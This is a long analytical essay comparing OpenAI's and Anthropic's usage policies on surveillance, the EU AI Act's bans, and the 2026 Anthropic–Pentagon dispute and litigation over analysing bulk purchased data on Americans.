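OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid attempts to compromise other people's privacy. For example, customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorisation.

A customer can aggregate, monitor, profile and distribute people's information without intercepting anything. Suppose an agency buys a city's phone locations from a data broker and asks a model to combine them with staff lists from local employers. The agency has not conducted electronic surveillance as FISA defines it, but it has aggregated people's information. If it then asks for a description of each phone's owner, it has profiled those people, and if it sends the descriptions to their landlords, it has distributed their information. The protest request might not count as monitoring, either here or under Senator Slotkin's bill,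 but it would still count as aggregating. The list omits collecting and storing, but its four verbs are only examples, so OpenAI could object to those acts too.

The rest of the sentence is less clear. The marchers' posts are public, but a list of who marched shows who opposes the government, and the GDPR treats political opinions as sensitive. OpenAI does not explain whether public facts become "sensitive information" when someone compiles them.

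"Their authorization" most naturally means permission from the people the information is about. A detective's warrant is permission from a judge, not from the suspect, so it does not satisfy this clause.

### How closely OpenAI follows the EU AI Act

OpenAI uses the words "you may never" to introduce five further bans that follow the AI Act's list. These bans apply to all its customers, including those in countries where the Act has no force.

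| Practice | EU AI Act | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Face databases | bans untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras | bans face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, wherever the pictures came from |
| Live identification in public | bans it for law enforcement, with exceptions | bans it for every customer and lists no exceptions |
| Scoring and sorting people | bans social scores that lead to unrelated or disproportionate treatment, and sorting by biometric data to infer certain traits | bans evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |
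| Emotions at work and in education | bans inferring them, except for medical or safety reasons | the same |
| Predicting crime | bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits | nearly the same |

OpenAI copied the EU AI Act's bans on inferring emotions at work or school and on predicting crime from profiling alone. It kept their gaps, so a call centre may still track its customers' anger. OpenAI's bans on building facial recognition databases without consent and on live biometric identification in public are much wider than the Act's. A shopping centre that scans faces for its own purposes breaks OpenAI's rule but not the Act's ban on live identification, which covers only law enforcement.

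OpenAI's ban on scoring is the widest because it applies whether or not the score leads to harmful treatment. A "presumed loyalty" score would break it even if an agency used the score only to decide whose file to read first. Taken literally, the ban also covers a teacher who asks a model to turn her notes on a pupil's behaviour into a school report. OpenAI presumably does not mean that, since elsewhere in the policy it lets customers automate high-stakes decisions in education, employment and credit if a person reviews them. A reviewer applying the ban has to guess which evaluations OpenAI means to forbid.

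The list of prohibited uses does not include identifying people after an event. But police who compare an earlier photograph with custody pictures are using a face database, and few of the people in it agreed to be included.

### Approval for police and intelligence agencies

OpenAI forbids customers from using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes unless it has reviewed and approved the use. The rule covers any task done for these purposes, so it applies to a detective summarising a witness statement as well as to one identifying people in a crowd.

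Besides approving an agency's access, OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" in the policy, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do, what safeguards exist and what it promises. Each exception covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. OpenAI does not list which restrictions it is willing to lift, so a police force might in principle get permission for a use that customers may "never" make. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them.

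How much a public policy achieves also depends on who sells the model. In 2023 OpenAI's rules forbade military use, yet the Pentagon used its models through Microsoft, which was licensed to offer them on its Azure cloud service under different policies. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* attributes this account to several OpenAI employees. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban in 2024. Since November 2026 it has required approval from any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers.

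### What OpenAI means by "mass domestic surveillance"

Approved agencies must also follow OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026. The company brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the drafting and give his independent judgment, and held listening sessions with staff. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that the principles also cover its existing work with the Department of War.

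Under the principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance. They define only the "domestic" part of the term, as a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". A student on a visa therefore has the same protection as a citizen. The rule also applies to allied governments, so a British agency would be conducting domestic surveillance if it monitored people in Leeds but not in Lyon.

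For "mass", the same sentence refers the reader to a definition "above", but the text above contains only a list of conduct. OpenAI will not help a government to do any of the following at home:

- collect, analyse or monitor in an "unauthorized or unconstrained" way
- work out a known person's sensitive traits and then put that person at a disadvantage because of them
- punish people for using their lawful rights
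- invent or doctor evidence, or back it up falsely

No item on this list depends on how many people the government watches. The list includes fabricating evidence against one person, which most people would not ordinarily call mass surveillance. An agency's lawyer could still argue that the word "mass" limits the whole list to large operations, and the text does not settle the point.

The first item matters most, and its meaning depends on the word "unauthorized". In the general policy, the person concerned has to give the authorisation. Here the word must refer to legal authority, because no intelligence agency asks its targets for permission. Authorised and constrained surveillance is therefore acceptable at any scale. The NSA's collection of nearly all American phone records had a court's approval and limits on searching for most of the time it ran. OpenAI could still have objected that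 the collection itself was unconstrained, since the limits applied only afterwards, but the government would have had a reasonable answer.

The "and" in the second item weakens it, because an agency that infers everybody's political loyalty and only stores the results has not yet disadvantaged anyone. OpenAI's general ban on inferring sensitive attributes would cover this, but an approved agency may be exempt.

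Under another of its principles, OpenAI does not support systems that decide by themselves that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. A model could gather the facts about a marcher, but an official would have to judge whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion.

OpenAI expects the meaning of its terms to become clearer through "case law", as in a common law system, where anyone can read and cite the judgments. But OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company" and to announce changes to the principles, so a new customer or a citizen may never learn how it decided an earlier case.

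OpenAI defends leaving so much to governments on democratic grounds. It argues that it is not elected, and that decisions about intrusions on privacy belong to governments as long as they are accountable and act within the rule of law. This is a serious argument against a company writing its own surveillance code, but it is weaker where the law has not caught up. OpenAI accepts that some legal frameworks may need to change before it deploys its models, and that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive work. For high-risk uses, it wants government overseers to have access, with audit logs and misuse classifiers added where the risk warrants them.

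### Anthropic's ban on tracking a person

Anthropic has no separate public code for governments. Its surveillance rules are in one section of its general policy and have grown with each version quoted here.

| Version | What customers may not track without consent | Police use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | a person's location, behaviour or communication | barred, except that American agencies could do back-office work, search for missing persons and run other analysis that respected civil liberties |
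| June 2024 | a person's physical location, emotional state or communication | barred, with similar exceptions for agencies of any country |
| November 2026 | a person's physical location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications or associations, or the person's property | no general bar, but bans on monitoring in investigations and on decisions about suspects |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade businesses to gather information on "an individual or group" in order to track them or report on their identity, under a heading about covert surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) dropped the word "covertly" and the reference to groups. Removing the reference to groups made little difference, because a customer who tracks a group of marchers is tracking each marcher. Without the word "covertly", customers could no longer defend surveillance by saying it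 was not secret.

"Associations" fits the protest request most closely of the additions in the current text, because marching with other people is an association. "Property" covers a car or a phone. The reference to previously collected data covers most of what a language model would do. A customer who gives Claude a year of old messages and asks what one woman has been doing breaks the rule as much as one who watches her live. Benjamin Wittes would limit "surveillance" to covert acquisition, and he does not want such bans to cover this kind of analysis.

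Anthropic also forbids customers to build or improve the surveillance capabilities of tools meant for these uses. A programmer who asks Claude to speed up the database behind a tracking app breaks the rule even if no personal data passes through the model. A reviewer would see only ordinary code unless the programmer mentioned its purpose.

Some other rules depend on the customer's purpose. Customers may not unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". A company that checks a supplier's directors before signing a contract seems to be allowed. But "surveil" appears in the list without a definition, so the rule relies on the term it is meant to clarify. The privacy section similarly forbids selling profiles that customers compile without people's knowledge and agreement, but only if the profiles further a use the policy already prohibits.

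Anthropic has loosened its wording in two places. In 2023 and 2024 it forbade scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour outright, but now it forbids them "without notification or their consent". A government could announce a loyalty score in its official gazette and claim to have notified everyone. The policy would still forbid it to monitor people's communications without their consent, even if it notified them. Anthropic has also added an exception for medical or safety reasons to its ban on inferring emotions, which had no exceptions in 2024.

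Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. It says they were made partly because customers needed examples of how the old rules apply to Claude's longer and more independent work, and partly because Anthropic had seen new patterns of surveillance misuse during the year. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German product teams, warns against dismissing clarifications, because a client or a company's own lawyers can now quote the explicit text. It adds that a business cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI agent tracked someone on its own initiative, since Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do.

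Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic also used to penalise only violations it had learned of, and now needs only to suspect one. This is probably unavoidable for a rule about consent. A request to find somebody's home address looks the same whether or not that person agreed, so a company that waited for proof would almost never act. But an honest customer, such as the sociologist with a consent form from every marcher, could lose access until she produced the forms. The policy names programmes in which cybersecurity and life sciences customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, but none for people whose work resembles surveillance.

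### Police complaints and tailored contracts

Anthropic's limits on law enforcement use of Claude caused friction well before its dispute with the Pentagon. In September 2025 Semafor reported that the company had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of American citizens. Trump administration officials complained that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics, and that the rules' vague wording allowed this. The refusals mattered to contractors because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

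Anthropic had explained its position a month earlier, when it announced the policy that took effect that September. It said the older exceptions for police had confused people and that the simpler wording did not change what it allowed. The policy still banned surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and police could still use Claude for back-office work and suitable analysis.

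The officials were partly right that the policy is vague. Anthropic forbids any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs the liberty" of a person, and every lawful arrest impairs somebody's liberty. The complaint is weaker for the core rule, which concerns surveillance without consent. The 2024 wording already covered suspects, since they have not consented to being watched, and the current text explicitly lists "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" as an example.

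The new text also allows police officers and courts to use Claude for legal research and analysis, but not to make or suggest decisions on whom to investigate, charge, arrest or prosecute. For example, a detective may ask how courts have treated searches of a suspect's car, but may not upload witness statements and ask which man to look at first.

Since June 2024 Anthropic has reserved the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its usage restrictions to the customer's mission and legal authorities. Anthropic must judge that the contract and the safeguards are adequate to reduce the harms that the policy addresses. Unlike OpenAI's principles, the clause names no use that every government contract must exclude, so Anthropic had to negotiate its red lines with the Pentagon. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent clause for private businesses, while OpenAI can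 grant exceptions to partners of any kind.

In a statement on its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI argued that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies to restrain national security customers, and that its own approach protected better against unacceptable use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces the statement in *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*.

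### The six questions

The table sets the three current texts against the questions that any ban has to settle.

| Question | OpenAI, general policy | OpenAI, principles for governments | Anthropic, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is the customer watching? | anyone, anywhere | people within the government's own jurisdiction | anyone, anywhere |
| Who is watching? | any customer; police and intelligence agencies need approval | governments | any customer, including police |
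| What data? | private or sensitive information | not specified | location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications, associations |
| Which acts? | aggregating, monitoring, profiling, distributing, classifying | collecting, analysing, monitoring; using inferred traits against people; retaliating | targeting, tracking, scoring; compiling dossiers to harm or surveil; building tools for it |
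| How many people? | one is enough | no number | one is enough |
| What excuses it? | the person's authorisation, or an exception from OpenAI | legal authority and constraints | the person's consent, a listed exemption, or a government contract |

Other large suppliers used similar tests in policies published in 2024 and 2025. Google's rules for generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbade customers to track or monitor people without their consent. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services banned ongoing surveillance and persistent tracking of an individual without valid consent, and barred American police departments from using the services for facial recognition. Meta's policy for its Llama models, which anybody can download and run, instead allowed customers to process private information about people if they had obtained the right to do so under applicable law. Meta's policy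 could therefore permit a police force with a warrant to monitor someone without consent, which Google's rules prohibited.

Analysing more people can even make a use more acceptable. Anthropic exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, so a city may ask Claude how many people cross the main square each hour, and the figures reveal less about each person as the crowd grows. Wittes's study of vaccination patterns would normally qualify too. The exemption is limited because aggregated figures can still identify someone, as when a table of attendance by street and age group includes a street's only ninety-year-old.

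### What consent means in practice

Consent is an odd test for investigations. Intelligence and human rights law most readily justify watching a person when there is evidence against him, but a consent rule protects him as much as anyone else. He is also less likely to agree when the investigator has better reasons for watching him. These policies therefore forbid some searches that every court discussed so far would allow. Police can seek access through OpenAI's approval process or a government contract with Anthropic. A private investigator hired by a widow to find the man who emptied her savings account has neither option, unless OpenAI treats the investigator as a special partner.

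The companies can defend a rule without exceptions because a stalker can describe himself as an investigator, and they have no way to check. Such a rule blocks some legitimate searches, but people can still carry them out by other means.

Journalists usually work without the consent of the people they expose. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance section, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". A reporter who follows a minister's yacht through public shipping data is tracking a person's property without consent, which the section prohibits, so on a literal reading the exemption does not cover the reporter. The exemption makes sense only if it permits tracking for a story but not tracking by someone who poses as a reporter to harass people. Even then, a reporter who unmasks a corrupt official behind an anonymous account intends consequences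 that the official will regard as harm. OpenAI's policy has no exemption for journalism, so a reporter tracking the yacht would have to argue that its position is not private information.

Anthropic's usage policy classes evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the result and the employer must tell the worker that AI was involved. The policy's surveillance section requires consent for tracking an individual's communications or online activities. A manager may therefore ask Claude to assess an employee's sales reports after telling her, but needs her consent before having it monitor her chat messages for signs that she is looking for another job.

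In December 2025, an older Anthropic help page, *Using agents according to our usage policy*, barred customers from using agents to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent". Under that wording, an employer might only have to post a notice. The usage policy requires consent, so an employer who relied on the help page today would be taking a risk.

Employees often have little real choice about consenting to monitoring. Someone who signs a monitoring clause on her first day knows she may lose the job if she refuses, and European data protection regulators are reluctant to treat such consent as freely given. Cornelißen advises German companies that analyse individual employees' communications to have proper consent or another legal basis. The GDPR allows other legal bases, but Anthropic's policy does not accept them in place of consent, so a company with a works agreement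 that satisfies a German court could still break the policy.

Neither company's policy deals with parents who monitor their children. A six-year-old cannot give meaningful consent to a location tracker, and the law generally lets her parents decide for her. Few people would expect Anthropic to close their account. A sixteen-year-old whose father has Claude summarise her messages every night is a harder case. Anthropic exempts consumer apps "where a user has opted in", but the user here is the father, not the daughter he is tracking. The same sentence refers to tracking "that individuals have agreed to", which suggests that the daughter must agree. Adults who care for a parent with dementia face the same difficulty over consent.

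A user who uploads her inbox has agreed to the analysis, but the hundreds of people who wrote to her have not. Anthropic's rules probably don't cover those people, because she isn't targeting or tracking them, much as American law treats a surveillance target's correspondents as incidental. That changes if she asks what one of them has been doing since March, because she is then tracking that person.

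A consent rule also permits much surveillance that would count as mass surveillance under the number test. A bank that screens the transactions of thirty million customers for money laundering watches all of them without suspecting any, and Anthropic gives this as an example of tracking that people have agreed to. But few customers read the terms they accepted, and they could not have found a bank that doesn't screen, because the law requires it. Most people would probably accept the screening because its purpose is narrow and legitimate, rather than because customers agreed to it. A social media company could get the same kind of agreement from its users for a much worse purpose.

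## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the analysis of purchased data

Anthropic's general usage policy forbids customers to track people without their consent, a rule that no intelligence agency could work under. The company therefore gave its American military customers looser terms but kept a ban on the mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the ban, while its spokesman said the department had no interest in such surveillance. According to several accounts of the talks, the two sides fell out over whether the ban covered an agency buying Americans' phone locations and browsing histories and having a model analyse them.

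### The agreements of July 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software. In March 2025 the Pentagon began to use Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, which can handle top secret documents. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

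The Intercept, a news site, sued for the paperwork with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reported in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and warfighting.

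A purpose that broad does not rule out analysing data about Americans. Anthropic's usage terms set the limit, and they became public through the litigation. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a federal court that the terms for Claude Gov dropped some of the restrictions on civilian customers. They would still have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. While these terms were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

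Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in a statement that the two uses had "never been included in our contracts with the Department of War". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described excluding them as an attempt to seize a veto over military operations.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it and its contractors use every version of Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for uses that crossed its two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

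According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, the other three companies had already agreed to lift, for their unclassified military work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. A senior official told Axios that there was considerable grey area around what the red lines covered, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block something. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied this.

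Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, disagreed over surveillance in emails that came out in court in mid-2026. On 15 February Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent might have got lost "in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Michael called the guardrails "just not workable". Amodei objected to the "all lawful uses" standard because American law permits domestic surveillance, and he told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines" (The Next Web, *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart*, 2026). Michael held stock in xAI at the time, and some have questioned his role because of this.

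Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that the company endangered national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

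### The phrase on which the talks failed

Negotiations continued until the deadline. At one point the Pentagon sent language that seemed to accept the red lines, but Amodei said it contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", according to PPC Land. Such an exception lets the customer decide whether the ban applies, so the new language would have changed very little.

On the last day, the Pentagon was prepared to remove such wording. The Decoder, summarising reports in *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times*, identifies the remaining obstacle as the analysis of bulk data on Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. *The Atlantic*'s list also included search histories, questions people had asked chatbots, and credit card transactions, all of which an agency could cross-reference.

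People briefed on the talks told *The New York Times* that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was not on the call, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth declared the talks over shortly afterwards.

Amodei gave a similar account in a leaked memo to staff. He wrote that in the last stage of the talks the Pentagon was ready to agree to the company's terms, provided that Anthropic took out a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called the phrase "the single line in the contract" that exactly matched the scenario that worried Anthropic most, The Decoder reported. The memo also accused the administration of punishing Anthropic for not donating to Trump, and Amodei apologised for it within days,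 according to Fortune (2026). The accounts agree, but they may all come from Anthropic's side, since the Pentagon has not published the drafts.

If they are right, Anthropic was not applying the number test. EFF calls the Section 702 programme mass surveillance because of its scale, yet Anthropic was prepared to help analyse the data it collects. The company apparently based its limit on how the government had obtained the data. A court at least reviews the procedures for Section 702, but nobody outside the government has to approve a purchase from a data broker.

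### The designation and two lawsuits

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

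Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal letters on 4 March. The letters relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | a procurement law for sensitive military systems, first passed in 2011 | the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
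| First ruling | March 2026: blocked the government's measures while the case continued | 8 April 2026: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic | 25 September 2026: for the government, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Latest known position | ruling still in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision | request for rehearing undecided on 20 November 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its position and called Hegseth's action "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The law at issue covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no reason to think that a company that openly insists on restrictions would do so.

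The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude from the start. In April its judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News'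 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

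Neither court has decided what "mass surveillance" means. Lin wrote in March that the public dispute over who should set the limits was not hers to settle, and that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a supplier that openly enforces a usage limit against the Pentagon, such as a surveillance ban, risks losing more than that contract.

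### Why an agency can buy what it may not demand

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant to search somebody's home or papers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that the amendment does not protect records people hand over to a company, such as cheques deposited at a bank or numbers dialled through a phone company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of taking part in a series of shop robberies, and used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant to obtain 127 days of location records from his phone company. The records held 12,898 location points, about 100 a day. The justices ruled five to four that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days or more of such records, and normally needs a warrant. Chief Justice John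 Roberts stressed how much the records reveal about a person's life, and how cheaply the police can use them to reconstruct the past movements even of someone they had no interest in at the time.

The FBI had compelled Carpenter's phone company to hand over his records. Roberts called the ruling narrow and declined to consider collection methods that involve foreign affairs or national security. Government lawyers conclude that *Carpenter* does not apply when a company sells its data willingly. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data. A senior Pentagon official later told Wyden he knew of no law or judgment requiring a court order for data that foreign adversaries and private companies can buy as easily as the government can.

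There are reasonable arguments for and against this reading. A warrant protects people from compulsion, and an agency that buys data compels nobody. But Roberts's reasoning rested mainly on what the records reveal, and they reveal just as much when an agency buys them. Like Carpenter, a person whose weather app sells their location data to a broker has not chosen to share it with the FBI.

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 has a similar gap. It generally forbids phone and internet companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give the same records, though not the contents of messages, to private buyers. A broker can therefore buy the records and resell them to an agency that would need a court order to get them from the phone company. The statute does not cover many apps that collect location data.

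The military's rules make buying data even easier. The 2016 manual that governs intelligence work on Americans counts information as "publicly available" if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase". Under that definition, a file of a million people's movements is publicly available if a broker will sell it to anyone who can pay, even if most of those people don't know it exists.

### What agencies have bought

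The fullest official account comes from a January 2022 report by a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence. The panel found that purchased data was "generally less strictly regulated" than other information because agencies treated it as publicly available, The Spokesman-Review reported. It also found that this data could reveal people's private behaviour and social connections. Its first recommendation was that the agencies find out what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

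Officials have disclosed some of the purchases separately:

- *Phone locations.* The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it paid for location data from smartphones around the world, including phones in the United States. It kept the American data apart, and had let analysts search it five times in two and a half years.
- *Internet records.* The NSA's director confirmed in December 2023 that the agency bought records of internet traffic, some of it entirely domestic. These show which computers exchanged data, without the contents. He said the NSA did not buy locations of phones known to be in the United States.
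- *Immigration and border enforcement.* In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had broken privacy rules when using purchased location data. One employee had used it to track coworkers.

The five searches of American phone locations suggest that the agency was cautious, at least at that time. The coworkers' case shows what can happen when the main safeguard is an employee's restraint. The employee's conduct would not count as mass surveillance under any of the usual tests, but it required a bulk dataset.

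In May 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework with extra safeguards for sensitive purchased data, but it lets agencies make the decisions without a judge's approval. In support of Anthropic, the civil liberties organisations ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit how broadly the government collects data and warned about the dangers of applying AI to that data.

### Bills to close the gap

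The best-known proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Wyden and the Republican senator Rand Paul first introduced in 2021. It would bar intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended.

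Reformers have since tied the issue to the renewal of Section 702. Jeramie Scott, who directs surveillance oversight at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cited the breakdown of Anthropic's talks when he urged Congress, before renewing the programme, to stop agencies from buying data to avoid the warrant requirement. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 without a deal on such purchases. Congress had still not closed this gap in the law when Just Security published Faiza Patel's article on it in July 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the new Congress sits in January 2027.

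Senator Slotkin's bill on military AI would let the Pentagon keep buying data but restrict what it may do with the data afterwards. A purchase ban would protect the marchers even from agencies that use ordinary software instead of AI, while Slotkin's rule would also cover data that agencies already hold or obtain without paying.

### Is it surveillance to analyse data that somebody else collected?

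An analyst with purchased data could answer the protest request without photographing anybody. Location files usually identify phones by an advertising number rather than the owner's name. The analyst searches for every phone that was in the square between two and four on Saturday and gets 4,000 numbers. Each phone spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at another. The analyst can then use property records and company websites to match those addresses to a name and an employer.

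An analyst might take 20 minutes to match one phone, so matching 4,000 would take about 1,300 hours, or about eight months of work. An AI agent could match them all in an afternoon. An interviewee in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) said the limitation "used to be on collection, and is now on analysis capabilities".

People who would not call this surveillance start from the law, which mostly regulates how the government acquires information. FISA defines electronic surveillance in terms of acquisition, and a detective who lawfully holds a file can usually reread it without a new warrant. Wittes applies the same idea to AI, writing that Claude has no "exclusionary rule" against thinking about material acquired by means it could not take part in. In his view, Anthropic should keep Claude from spying on Americans and leave the government's handling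 of lawfully acquired data to the government.

Wittes's ban would be stronger than a rule about communications in one respect, because it would cover the covert acquisition of any large dataset on Americans, even if the acquisition was legal. A secret bulk purchase of phone locations could therefore count. But an agency would need a language model after the purchase, for the 4,000 names. His rule would prohibit the purchase and still let Claude do the work that makes the data useful.

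On the other side, Amodei argued in his February statement, quoted by Axios, that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. The government may learn little about a marcher from any one record, but by combining records it can learn where she lives, whom she works for and what she thinks of the government. Patel writes in Just Security that when officials deny conducting mass domestic surveillance, they assume without saying so that the term excludes purchased records.

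John Peluso, a conservative policy analyst with little sympathy for Amodei's politics, uses a national firearms registry as an example in the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Gun owners have long opposed such a registry, but officials could use AI and purchased data to compile one without asking anybody to register. He mainly proposes reconsidering what companies may sell, so that AI suppliers would no longer decide the question.

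The case for including analysis is stronger. A man who buys a stranger's location history every week and reads it closely is watching her in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would be odd to exempt him because an app recorded the data. The objection to a flat ban on analysing purchased data is that it would stop some harmless work. A Pentagon security officer might buy location data that a foreign spy could also buy, to check whether it reveals which phones travel to a secret base each morning. The data would show the movements of many Americans, but the officer would be trying to protect them. A ban on the "analysis of bulk acquired data" could have forbidden this, depending on the surrounding wording.

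### Who decides which lawful missions go ahead

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon's stated aim was to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Parnell said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

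The last part is the most persuasive. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. A commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know that the model will do the work, because a refusal partway through could get people killed. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, though he also criticised the lack of clear rules.

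The claim that mass surveillance is already illegal is weaker, because it depends on the definition. Tapping every American's phone without warrants would certainly be illegal, but analysing a purchased file of their locations is legal under the government's reading of *Carpenter*. Parnell's assurance and Michael's reported request for commercial data are consistent only if the Pentagon does not count such analysis as mass surveillance. If it did, accepting a contractual ban would have meant giving up only the principle that suppliers should not write such bans.

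Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is an exception because it is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The company also told the court that Claude might retrieve much more information than an analyst intended and accidentally break privacy laws.

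Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told Axios that the department had sufficient rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and that the dispute was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". That may explain how the dispute became so bitter, but rules on AI and weapons do not settle whether an agency may build a profile of every phone owner in a city from data it has bought.

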